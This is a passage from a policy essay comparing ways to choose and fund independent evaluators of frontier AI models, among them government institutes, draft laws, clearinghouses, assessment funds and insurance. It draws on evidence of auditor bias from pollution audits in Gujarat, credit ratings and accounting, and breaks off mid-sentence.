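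The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) proposed compulsory federal testing before the draft SAFE AI Act did. Its secure testing programme was meant mainly to give Congress evidence for future oversight. The SAFE AI Act goes further by tying the tests to standards that companies must meet.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reached a similar conclusion. In September, he called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) for every developer to admit embedded evaluators with access like an employee's, and committed Anthropic to doing so. The White House accord later encouraged outside checks across the industry. At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five principles for legislation, one of which would require embedded evaluators.

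A separate principle calls for mandatory testing by government agencies, private organisations they license, or both. The government could block the release or internal use of a dangerous model, under a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary decisions. The law would require companies to give embedded evaluators "roughly employee-like access" (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

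In Stanton's account, the principle does not specify who would choose the embedded evaluators. If developers chose them, the law would make Anthropic's present arrangement with METR compulsory for all developers, including the developer's power to pick a sympathetic evaluator. If the government chose them, the result would be close to the SAFE AI Act. "Employee-like" also needs a definition, because a junior engineer and a head of security have access to very different information.

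Some critics distrust the source of the proposal. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, responded to the September essay by asking whether the industry should regulate itself at all, and noted that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged that a draft bill the company was circulating in October was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The November principles are firmer, at least on the power to block a model. But they are only principles, and the October draft is a reason to wait for the legal text.

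| | UK institute now | US centre now | SAFE AI Act draft | Amodei's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers take part? | No | Formally, no | Yes | Yes |
| Who chooses the testers? | Institute | Centre | Government | Government agencies or bodies they license for testing; open for embedded evaluators |
| Who sets the access? | Developer and institute, by agreement | Developer and centre, by agreement | Probably the regulator, within the law | The law, at a "roughly employee-like" level for embedded evaluators |
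| Can the government block a model on the results? | Not through the institute | Not through the centre's agreements | Yes | Yes |

### When access depends on goodwill

If an institute needs a developer's permission to test a model, the developer can withdraw it. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations told Senate leaders in September that voluntary commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow". Even if the developer pays the institute no fee, the institute's staff know that they could lose early access to the next model if they publish an embarrassing report. The December test can't show how well the UK institute resists this pressure, because the results agreed with OpenAI's own rating. A report that contradicted a developer would be better evidence.

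Developers also have something to lose by ending cooperation. A company that shut out the UK institute after a bad report would look as if it were hiding something, and governments are large customers that can also change the law. These risks probably keep the big developers cooperating in normal times. They are less likely to do so if a company is in financial trouble, its model is dangerous and a rival is about to launch.

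Legislation would be a more reliable solution. The European Commission can already demand access under Article 92 of the AI Act, and the SAFE AI Act would require similar access in the United States. The dependence on goodwill is therefore a flaw in the British and American arrangements that governments could fix while still testing models themselves. The American bill may be hard to pass, though. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto AI regulation.

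A test can be useful even if the tester cannot block the model, though Hatheway complains that reviewing a model "without consequence" is not meaningful oversight. After the Zero Energy results, the NCSC told organisations to reassess their defences, which they can do whether or not OpenAI withdraws the model.

### Too few testers

Nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, according to Hatheway, and public salaries rarely match private ones. Embedding evaluators in companies would require more people than occasional testing does. Ten evaluators in each of six companies would total 60, while the EU's evaluation unit has 36 people.

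Money would help government testing institutes. A House draft from June 2026 would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least twice that much in evaluation per year, on average.

Governments can partly make up for their shortage of specialists by hiring outside ones for particular jobs, as the UK institute did with SpecterOps, and by using the same test on several companies' models. The institute expects to test other developers' frontier models in future (AI Security Institute, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). The Zero Energy test can still show whether those models have caught up with the two that solved it. But since the strongest models now succeed, the test can distinguish between them only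 by how quickly and cheaply they do so, and developing a replacement will require the same scarce specialists.

### Politics and national champions

Ministers can redirect a government institute more easily than METR. Hatheway describes CAISI as largely concerned with national security, and cites a report that industry sources considered it "sidelined" after the Trump administration reorganised it. In May the White House was considering whether the National Security Agency and other security officials should oversee model reviews. Intelligence agencies know a lot about hacking, but they may prefer to keep a finding secret, particularly if a new ability would be useful to them. They also have less reason to study harms such as the misuse of personal data.

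Congress or Parliament could limit political interference by giving an institute a statutory remit, a director who is hard to dismiss and a duty to publish at least a summary of each test. Amodei's defined procedure for blocking a model would also help, because officials would have to give reasons. These measures are meant to make political direction visible. An elected government could still change the institute's priorities by law, and it should be able to, because public bodies ought to be accountable.

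Governments also want their own companies to succeed. Official American policy is to seek global technological dominance. The US centre's 2025 report on DeepSeek found that the Chinese models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost and security, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented it as proof that American AI dominates. The findings may well have been accurate, but a reader would trust the centre more if it were equally willing to publish bad news about an American developer.

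Foreign testers are the best check on this bias. Britain has less reason to flatter OpenAI than the United States does, although it wants American investment and uses American models in its public services. A government also has reason to want accurate results about its own companies' models, because its hospitals and power grid would be among the targets of an attack. But this gives officials more incentive to learn the results themselves than to tell the public.

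### One tester's blind spots

If every developer took the same government test, they could all miss the same danger. The UK's AI Security Institute acknowledges many of the limits of its methods. After testing Mythos Preview in April, it wrote that its ranges lacked active defenders and did not penalise a model for setting off alarms. It had also capped each run at 100 million tokens, and the model was still improving when it reached the cap. The ranges may therefore have made attacks look easier than they are, while the cap may have hidden some of the model's ability. Nobody knows whether these errors cancel out.

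Comparisons across companies can mislead for a similar reason. According to The Decoder, the institute said its tests might slightly understate what open-weight models can do because it had not tuned the tests for them. A government that relied on the seven-month gap might have a little less time than it thought.

A government also cannot solve this problem just by writing its testing methods into law. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that a proposed federal framework for frontier AI depended on evaluation methods that do not yet exist. If a government adopts an official test too early, developers could keep preparing for it even after researchers have found a better one.

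The obvious solution is to keep using other testers as well. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges in the firm's FrontierCyber tests, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. That was a sharp improvement, but the model still failed more than 60% of the challenges, whereas Zero Energy had shown a change from complete failure to complete success. A minister who had seen only the government's results would not have known how much the model could still improve.

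## An independent clearinghouse, fund or insurer as allocator

A clearinghouse would match evaluators to developers without building models or regulating the companies that do. It could be a nonprofit that keeps a register of evaluators, a fund that pays them, or an insurer that wants to know how likely a model is to cause an expensive accident. Developers would no longer choose who tests their models, and governments would not have to hire every evaluator.

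In early December 2026, nobody outside the companies and governments assigned evaluators to unreleased frontier AI models. Some parts of an independent allocator did exist. Developers had pooled money for safety research, evaluators had agreed on minimum conditions for their work, and a few insurers sold AI cover. Six American companies had promised to hire auditors by 31 December, but each would choose its own, Stan reports.

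### A common pot

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes an AI Assessment Fund that would select and pay the assessors. Each leading company would contribute a small share of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, perhaps 0.05%. The aim is to avoid a repeat of Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions in consulting fees from the company and ignored signs of fraud.

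The top companies' capital spending ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion, so each would have paid roughly $10 million to $50 million. The computing credits for the Hugging Face investigation cost about $400,000, so even the smallest contribution would have covered about 25 times that amount, not counting the investigators' salaries. But the formula favours companies that rent computers, because they mostly record the rent as an operating cost, while Google owns many of its data centres and counts them as capital spending. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing, so they might pay surprisingly little. A charge on all spending on AI computing would be fairer.

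An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. It would decide who qualifies as an assessor, approve a range of methods, give assessors a protected channel for reporting interference, and penalise companies that retaliate. The plan is less specific about access, which must be "sufficient", perhaps through secure test environments, but which the fund could not force a company to provide.

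Rival developers have already paid into a smaller fund. In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the AI Safety Fund to support academic research on evaluation techniques. Mobile World Live reported that the Meridian Institute, a nonprofit, would distribute the money with advice from outside experts, company representatives and grant specialists. The developers' willingness to share funding doesn't show that they would let a fund's managers choose who tests their models.

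Kalkar and colleagues propose a compulsory fund with a protected reserve to pay for second opinions. If Google disputed a finding, the fund's administrator could send in evaluators who had taken no part in the original test.

### The credit-rating board that was never built

In 2010, the United States came close to creating an assignment board for credit rating agencies. Before the financial crisis, banks that packaged mortgages into bonds chose and paid the agencies that rated them. An agency that gave a poor rating risked losing the next deal, and many bonds with the highest rating turned out to be nearly worthless.

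On 13 May 2010 the US Senate voted 64 to 35 for an amendment by Senator Al Franken to create a Credit Rating Agency Board under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator. Most of the board's members would have represented investors. The board would have picked a qualified agency to give each complex new bond its first rating. It could have used a lottery, a rota or a system that rewarded accuracy, but it could not have considered which agency the bank selling the bond preferred. The bank would still have paid for the first rating, and could have bought more from agencies of its choice.

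The final law, the Dodd-Frank Act, left the decision on whether to create such a board to the SEC. Section 939F told the SEC to study the matter for two years and then set up an assignment system if it judged one necessary or appropriate. Any such system had to follow the Senate's plan unless the SEC found a better alternative. The SEC staff's December 2012 report set out several options and recommended a public discussion instead of choosing one. The SEC held that discussion in May 2013 but never created a board.

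Rating agencies had opposed the plan, and critics reasonably objected that agencies with guaranteed work might try less hard to be accurate, that investors might mistake an assigned rating for a government endorsement, and that the board would have to judge which agencies were any good. But the immediate reason the board doesn't exist is that Congress let the SEC decide whether to create it. A law that asked an AI regulator to study a clearinghouse could easily fail to create one for the same reason.

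Assigning AI evaluators would be easier than assigning rating agencies in one respect, because developers release perhaps dozens of important models a year, compared with thousands of bonds. Judging the evaluators would be harder, because a rating agency's mistakes show up when bonds default, while a missed danger in an AI model may never cause an accident. An AI clearinghouse would also need to address a gap in Franken's plan, since a developer that disliked its assigned evaluator's report could hire a friendlier evaluator and publicise that result instead.

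### An industry-funded testing body

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed an American standards body to test frontier models. He based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). As Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy explain, brokerage firms fund FINRA, which oversees them under the SEC's supervision.

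The new body would get most of its money from industry, but its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. It would test models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological threats, working with federal agencies and national laboratories on matters of national security. At first it would consult developers about the tests, but later it would write its own and keep them secret so that companies couldn't train their models to pass them.

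Hassabis would have companies share models voluntarily "up to 30 days before release". This is close to the 20 business days that the EU Code suggests, though "up to" sounds like a maximum. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could sell it in the United States. Hassabis does not specify whether testers would see activations or use a helpful-only version.

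This body would mainly be another tester of models, rather than a way to match testers with developers. It would allocate evaluators only if it chose which outside auditors helped with its assessments, and Hassabis mentions such auditors only briefly.

OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body based on Hassabis's idea, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The companies originally wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), citing The Information, reports that they now plan to go ahead without federal oversight and hope to launch by early 2027. The authority would set standards for testing models before release and for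 certifying outside auditors. If developers still hired the auditors, the industry would control both who qualified and who got the work.

FINRA's record is a reason for caution. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reports that in the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted", it labelled none. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises law firms on securities cases, found at least 13 that it thought deserved the label. A former head of enforcement at FINRA said its fines were so low that some large firms found it cheaper to pay them than to comply. The SEC oversees FINRA, but no equivalent regulator would oversee the AI companies' authority. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, called for a clear path from voluntary to compulsory participation in Hassabis's scheme, and for independent audits of whether companies meet its standards.

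### Letting universities and nonprofits vet researchers

In 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbour for people whom no developer has invited to test its models. Developers would promise not to take legal action over good-faith safety research and not to suspend the accounts of people doing it.

A company needs a way to tell researchers from attackers, but if it decides alone, it can turn away its critics. Under the proposal, it could let universities or nonprofits vet applicants instead. The researchers would choose their own questions and find their own funding. They would usually still query the public version of the model, so the scheme would widen the pool of testers without giving them deeper access.

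Yale University has done something similar with medical data since 2011. That year Medtronic, a device maker, faced accusations that researchers it paid had understated the harms of Infuse, a product used in spinal surgery to make bone grow. Medtronic gave Yale its trial data and $2.5 million to fund independent reviews, and Yale chose the reviewers. It selected teams at the University of York in England and Oregon Health & Science University, which analysed the data separately. Both published their reviews in 2013 and found that Infuse had little or no benefit over an ordinary bone graft.

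The Yale Open Data Access (YODA) Project then became a permanent gatekeeper in 2014, when Johnson & Johnson agreed to let it make the final decision on requests for the company's clinical trial data. Researchers submit proposals, which the project publishes. Yale checks that each proposal has a genuine scientific purpose, and the company checks practical matters, such as whether it has the right to share the data and can protect patients' privacy. Approved researchers analyse the data in a secure online environment and agree to make their findings public. Johnson & Johnson pays for the service.

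YODA is good evidence that a company can fund a gatekeeper without controlling its decisions. But it handles records of finished trials, so a delay of several months does little damage. An AI evaluator may have only weeks with a model, and a leaked helpful-only version would be more dangerous than leaked trial data. Yale also has authority only because the companies granted it by contract.

### Insurers with money at stake

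*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay from the Institute for Law & AI, objects to licensing schemes in which developers select and pay their verifiers. It proposes compulsory liability insurance instead, so that insurers stake their own capital on each risk assessment.

Suppose an insurer offers Google $1 billion of cover for harm caused by a new model. If the chance of a full claim is 1% a year, the insurer should expect to lose $10 million a year. If the chance is 5%, it should expect to lose $50 million. It would be willing to spend $2 million on a test that showed which estimate was closer. The insurer would probably choose the evaluator, make access a condition of cover and include the cost in the premium. A lenient evaluator would lose the insurer money, so it would have good reason to hire a careful one.

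Google could still compare insurers, and the one that most underestimated the danger might offer the lowest premium. A larger problem is that insurers cap their payouts. If an accident did $1 trillion of harm, an insurer with a $1 billion policy would bear only a thousandth of the loss. It would have little reason to pay for tests for the worst catastrophic risks, which are frontier evaluators' main concern. Insurance seems better suited to smaller, more frequent harms, such as data leaks.

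The market isn't ready for compulsory cover either. Insurance Business' *AI must be blocked until independently audited, says Anthropic chief* notes that insurers have had new standard forms for excluding AI risks since January 2026. Beazley, Chubb and Munich Re offer AI cover through Google Cloud, but such arrangements are still rare. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says insurers are holding back because they cannot see which models their clients use or whether the promised controls exist, and so cannot price the risk. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and insurers never developed a good way to verify clients' security.

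Compulsory insurance might force developers to share that information. But as Koivula and Tlaie point out, it would work only if courts could hold developers liable for the harm their models cause. Otherwise there would be little to insure.

| Proposal | Who picks the evaluator | Who pays | Who sets access | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Assessment Fund | The fund | Developers, perhaps with donors | Not settled; the fund cannot compel it | Proposed |
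| Hassabis's standards body | The body tests models itself, with help from auditors | Mostly developers | Developers at first; the body might once testing became compulsory | Proposed; three developers plan a version without federal oversight |
| Safe-harbour vetting | Researchers apply; outside institutions vet them | Researchers' funders | Developer | Proposed |
| Compulsory insurance | Probably the insurer | Developers, through premiums | Probably the insurer, as a condition of cover | Proposed; some voluntary cover exists |

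### One assignment from start to finish

Suppose a clearinghouse exists and Halden, the imaginary company from the EU example, has joined it. Halden is preparing to release a model called H-4 and needs an outside test of the model's hacking skill.

1. Eighteen evaluators have registered. Each has passed a security check, shown what it can test and signed a standard contract. Each also declares its income from every developer, its staff's shares and former employers, and any job offers they have received.
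2. On day 1, 60 business days before the planned release, Halden notifies the clearinghouse. It explains what is new about H-4 and what its own tests found, but the model stays on Halden's servers.
3. Seven of the 18 evaluators can test hacking skill. The clearinghouse excludes two that earned money from Halden in the past year, one whose lead researcher owns Halden shares and one that has no staff free. On day 3 it draws one of the other three at random. Halden may object on security grounds, but not because it would prefer someone else.
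4. The evaluator writes a plan that names the version of the model, the question, the methods and the evidence it needs. It asks for a helpful-only version, activations and 20 business days. Halden doesn't want activations to leave its servers and offers to run the evaluator's analysis there. On day 12 an arbitrator accepts the offer.
5. Testing lasts from day 15 to day 34. The pool pays a fixed fee for a complete report, whatever the result, and covers extra computing if the evaluator needs to follow up something strange.
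6. On day 44 the evaluator sends the full report to Halden and the body that oversees evaluators. The clearinghouse publishes a shorter statement of what the evaluator tested, what it found and what it could not examine. It would do so even if Halden had withdrawn halfway through.

Several of these details come from Kalkar and colleagues, who also want reports to separate planned tests from exploratory ones. They would treat "insufficient evidence" as a valid finding, so that a company could not improve its result by withholding information.

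The random draw in step 3 removes the evaluator's expected loss of fees from writing a harsh report. If each test earned it $1 million, and a developer with a free choice rehired it 90% of the time after a favourable report but only 30% of the time after a harsh one, a harsh report would cost it (0.9 − 0.3) × $1 million, or $600,000, in expected fees. With a random draw among three evaluators, its chance of the next job is one in three whatever it writes, so the cost is zero. A pollution-audit experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat also combined random assignment with payment from a central pool. The clearinghouse would have to stop the evaluator from selling Halden other services afterwards, or the incentive to please Halden would return.

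Matching can be quick. Halden's tests begin on day 15 here, compared with day 31 in the EU example, because most of the contract work and security checks are already done. The process would slow down if every suitable evaluator were busy or the arbitrator had no deadline.

### Money, leverage and leaks

A pool breaks the financial link between a developer and its evaluator, but the clearinghouse still depends on the industry's money. If a large contributor threatened to leave, its managers might admit more agreeable evaluators to the register, which would be harder to notice than a single lenient report. Fixing contributions several years in advance would reduce this pressure, and a compulsory levy would reduce it further.

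Donors can have conflicts of interest too. The auditing institute AVERI's funders include Fathom, the AI Underwriting Company, and current and former employees of frontier developers, according to Fortune (2026). AVERI doesn't assign evaluators, but a clearinghouse with similar funders would need to disclose that some of them might gain from wider use of verifiers or insurance.

The lack of legal power is harder to fix. If a company refuses to join or withholds activations, a private clearinghouse can do little except announce the refusal. Miles Brundage, who founded AVERI, told Fortune that large corporate customers might demand audits before buying a model, and that insurers or investors could also apply pressure. Regulators could help without running the scheme. The EU's AI Office, for instance, might accept a clearinghouse's assignment as proof that an evaluator was qualified and independent,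 which would save Signatories some work and make evaluator shopping harder. None of this would help much with a company determined to keep outsiders away, so compulsory access still requires a law.

Developers would also worry about a body that knew every company's release plans. The clearinghouse can limit the damage from a leak by never holding models or weights and by deleting technical details once it has made a match. But random draws expose each company's secrets to more people. If Halden used one evaluator for six releases, one team would learn its systems. If each release instead had a fresh draw among the same three evaluators, the expected number of teams that would learn them is about 2.7 (3 × (1 − (2/3)^6)).

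Koivula and Tlaie want assessors to rotate after a set period, as auditors of listed British companies must. Charnock and colleagues warn that rotation sacrifices continuity, because newcomers have to learn each developer's systems, and that it works only if there are enough evaluators. A sensible compromise would be to assign each evaluator for a two-year term that the developer could not end early. The evaluator could then learn the developer's systems without having to please the developer to keep the job.

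### A short register

In the Halden example, only three of the 18 registered evaluators were candidates for one particular kind of test. Stricter conflict-of-interest rules might have left only one, and the clearinghouse would then have had no choice of evaluator.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* suggests that a count of participants can greatly overstate how many could run a test alone. It examines 12 African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025 and the roles of ten government institutes in three international testing exercises, looking at who designed each evaluation and who controlled the computing, funding and model access it depended on. Only two of the African projects, one by Sunbird AI in Uganda and one by the SAfriSenti team in South Africa, controlled both the design and these resources, and the study rates their independence as high. Of the ten institutes, Kenya's and Canada's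 had no record of running models in any of the exercises. Canada is a rich country, so national income cannot be the whole explanation.

The study does not cover every evaluator, and an institute may have done work that nobody recorded. It also defines independence partly as being able to run tests, so some link between independence and control of computing was inevitable. But the practical obstacles are clear enough. All 12 projects relied on temporary resources, and IrokoBench, a test of models in African languages, needed computing from five short-term sources.

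A clearinghouse could bring such groups onto the register by paying for their computing from its pool and negotiating model access that lasts several years. This could also improve the tests. In a 2025 exercise, automated scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and no Indian institution took part. Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing, but other institutes' tools scored the answers.

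Adding evaluators to the pool would not be enough if the newcomers resembled the existing ones. Kalkar and colleagues cite research describing how evaluators and developers' staff often share social circles and similar ideas about which AI risks matter, which could produce a "monoculture". If the clearinghouse chose at random among three such evaluators, the developer's preference would no longer affect the choice, but the evaluators would still share the same assumptions. The clearinghouse could start to broaden the pool by pairing an experienced evaluator with a newcomer from a different background, and paying both.

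## Does being chosen by the developer bend the findings?

Clearinghouses and assignment boards are worth building only if evaluators report differently when the developer picks them. Research on pollution auditing, credit rating and accounting suggests that companies can influence the findings of the auditors and rating agencies they hire. Nobody appears to have measured this effect in frontier AI, where most outside evaluators work under confidential contracts.

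### Sources of bias

Fees are the most familiar source of bias. An evaluator that depends on developers' fees has a reason not to upset them, and may favor them without noticing. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, rules in other fields typically treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. The paper loosely estimates that a thorough audit lasting several months would cost $1 million or more. To keep one such client below 10%, an evaluator would need more than $10 million a year in fees, which is probably beyond many specialist groups. Donations avoid this problem, but Koivula and Tlaie call them unpredictable and too small to support the whole field.

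Like the government institutes, a private evaluator that charges nothing can still fear losing access to the next model. Paying evaluators from a common pool wouldn't remove this fear if developers still decided whom to invite. The fear is weaker for organisations that have other work. When a reader on LessWrong compared evaluators' position to that of Enron's auditor, Buck Shlegeris agreed that the tension was "pretty concerning" but said that Redwood Research could survive being shut out.

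Individual testers can have conflicts of interest even when their organisation's finances raise no concern. A tester may own shares in the developer, be married to someone who works there or hope for a job there. Such ties are hard to avoid because the field is so small. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that dedicated evaluation groups and government institutes employ only a few hundred people full-time on frontier AI.

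A developer that controls publication can change what everyone else learns without influencing the evaluator's judgement. METR did its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements, and *Clarifying METR’s auditing role* explains that METR had no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. METR asked people not to call the work an audit.

Terms have improved since then, but some limits remain. Shlegeris notes that METR deliberately made its Frontier Risk Report, which covered four developers, very hard to use for comparing them. Some of its findings don't name the company. The reason is that companies share less when the results may be used to rank them. The public learned something about the industry that it would not otherwise have known, but the report was little help to a customer choosing between two of the four companies.

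Evaluator shopping can mislead people even if every evaluator is honest, has no conflict of interest and is free to publish.

### Shopping for an evaluator, a scope or a result

Suppose a model has a flaw and three evaluators are available. The strict one catches such flaws 90% of the time, the typical one 70% and the lenient one 40%. If a clearinghouse picks one at random, the chance of catching the flaw is the average, about 67%. If the developer wants a clean report and knows how strict each evaluator is, it picks the lenient one and the chance drops to 40%.

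A developer that wanted to find a flaw would pick a strict evaluator, and would be more likely to find it than if the evaluator were chosen at random. Some developers surely do want to know, especially when the results will stay inside the company. This is an advantage of developer choice, but someone reading a clean report can't tell whether the developer picked the evaluator to find flaws or to avoid finding them.

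A developer can also hire the strict evaluator and narrow the scope. Suppose the flaw is equally likely to lie in any of five parts of the system, and the contract covers two of them. The strict evaluator's chance of catching it is then 0.4 × 90%, or 36%, slightly below the lenient evaluator's chance with the full scope. The report could still be accurate in every sentence and carry a respected name. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from a US Commerce Department agency, called disclosure of an audit's scope and methods "critical" for this sort of reason. Without that disclosure, readers cannot compare audits.

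The third option is to commission several private tests and publish only the best result. Suppose three evaluators each have a 70% chance of catching the flaw. The chance that at least one of them clears the flawed model is

1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%.

If the developer had to publish all three reports, there would be about a 97% chance (1 − 0.3³) that at least one would reveal the flaw. If the developer can publish just one, the public is certain to learn of the flaw only if all three evaluators catch it, which happens 34% of the time (0.7³).

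Selective publication also makes a clean report weaker evidence than it seems. If one model in five has such a flaw and evaluators never raise false alarms, a single clean report from an evaluator that catches the flaw 70% of the time leaves about a 7% chance that the model has it. If the developer picked that report from three, the chance is about 14%. The reader sees the same document in both cases and can't tell which figure applies.

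These calculations assume that the three evaluators make mistakes independently. If they all used the same method, they would tend to miss the same flaws. The developer would then gain less from commissioning extra tests, and the public would gain less from seeing them all. There seems to be no public case of a frontier developer withholding bad reports and releasing a good one, but confidential contracts would make such a case hard to discover.

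### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best direct evidence comes from an experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, a state in western India, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to hire private auditors, who visited three times a year, measured emissions and reported to the state's pollution regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

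The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and limited each team to 15 plants a year. An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose its certificate for a false report. Reformers now propose similar safeguards for AI evaluators, but these failed in Gujarat. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, which was less than it usually cost to take and analyse the samples, so some auditors were evidently not taking all of them.

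The researchers worked with the regulator on a trial covering 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly placed about half of the plants under new rules for 2009 and 2010, while the rest continued as before. The new rules had four parts:

1. **Random assignment:** the researchers drew an auditor for each plant, and the plant had to use it.
2. **Central payment:** auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a common pool, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
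3. **Back-checks:** staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would check.
4. **Pay for accuracy:** in the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also checked a sample of plants still audited under the old rules, without telling the auditors in advance. The auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For particulates, a harmful form of air pollution, they reported that 93% of plants complied, but the colleges found that only 41% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' particulate readings fell just below the limit, where they would look acceptable without seeming too good.

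The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and these firms reported more violations at plants under the new rules, so better auditors replacing worse ones can't explain the change. Some misreporting continued under the new rules, with 39% of particulate readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

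Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. The reduction was mostly in water pollution and came mainly from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules raise the estimate, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Duflo and colleagues think those readings were genuine.

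Plants had good reason to respond to honest reports, because the regulator had cut off electricity or water to about one in ten of them in the year before the trial. A developer that receives a harsh report on its model usually faces no comparable penalty, so making AI evaluations more honest might change its behaviour less.

The experiment cannot isolate the effect of taking the choice of auditor away from the plant, because all four changes were introduced together. The improvement might have come largely from the back-checks or the higher pay. There is some weaker evidence on the individual changes. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began. Under the old rules, auditors also seem to have reported more accurately after the colleges had checked one of their plants.

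Duflo and colleagues argue that back-checks do little if plants can still reward auditors for a reputation for leniency, and that random assignment does little if the fee doesn't cover honest work. An AI clearinghouse that copied only the random assignment might therefore not get similar results.

AI evaluation also differs from measuring smoke. A second evaluator can repeat a test on a stored copy of a model, which is in some ways a cleaner check than returning to a chimney ten days later. But AI evaluators are more likely to leave out a question than to invent a number, and repeating the same test would not expose the omission. Outright fabrication is probably much rarer in AI than it was in Gujarat, because METR and Apollo Research publish under their own names and have reputations to protect, whereas Gujarat's auditors wrote reports that the regulator hardly used. The experiment is more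 relevant to the many judgement calls an evaluator makes, such as how hard to keep trying after a model refuses.

### Credit ratings and company accounts

Evidence on credit ratings comes closer to isolating the effect of fees. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia, which compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the agency paid by companies plausibly had more business at stake.

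The two agencies might have disagreed for honest reasons, such as different methods, but those reasons don't easily explain why the disagreement grew with the fees at risk. They could still explain it if companies that bring an agency a lot of business differ from the rest in other ways. In 2010, Congress considered a rating assignment board meant to weaken the link between fees and ratings.

Accounting research found that companies were more likely to change auditors after an unfavourable opinion on their accounts, but that the new auditors were not noticeably more lenient. This long seemed reassuring, but the comparison is flawed because a company in poor financial health will probably get a bad opinion from almost any auditor.

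*Do Companies Successfully Engage in Opinion-Shopping?* (Lennox, 2000) used a statistical model to estimate what would have happened if British companies had stayed with auditors they left, or left auditors they kept. The model predicted that they would have received unfavourable audit opinions more often. This suggests that companies succeed in shopping for favourable opinions, sometimes by keeping an agreeable auditor. The evidence is weaker than a randomised trial would provide, because it depends on modelling events that never took place.

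It still matters for AI, because a rule requiring developers to explain why they changed evaluators would not apply to a company that had found a lenient evaluator and kept it.

### The dispute over METR

*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that in September 2026 some White House officials and AI executives thought the existing safety groups were too close to the leading AI companies. Critics singled out people at METR, the best-known AI evaluator, among others. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also left to work at METR.

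METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier developers, and a spokesperson said Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials added that the field has always been small and people from the companies are well suited to testing models.

The point about funding is a good answer to a charge of bias from fees. METR also refuses donations from frontier companies' employees, though it still benefits from free model usage. But the critics mostly complained about personal ties, which a funding policy can't address. The timing of Christiano's appointment is more relevant, because a spouse who joins a board after an investigation is a weaker conflict than one who already sits on it. Curi also gives no evidence that any of these ties changed a finding. For future work on OpenAI, METR could assign other staff or disclose the connection. Its policy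 is to reduce conflicts where possible and disclose any that remain in its reports.

Evaluators can't easily avoid hiring people from AI developers. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, has argued that developers' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they train their models. METR therefore has to compete with those companies for staff. Excluding everyone who has worked for a developer would make evaluators look more independent, but it would remove some of the people most likely to notice a bad argument.

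Critics also objected to some evaluators' links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good. Many of its members worry about catastrophic risks from AI, so any bias from these links probably makes evaluators too pessimistic. A developer looking for a flattering report would avoid such evaluators, so taking the choice away from developers wouldn't remove this bias.

### When evaluators published bad news

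Developers' chosen evaluators have published unwelcome findings several times:

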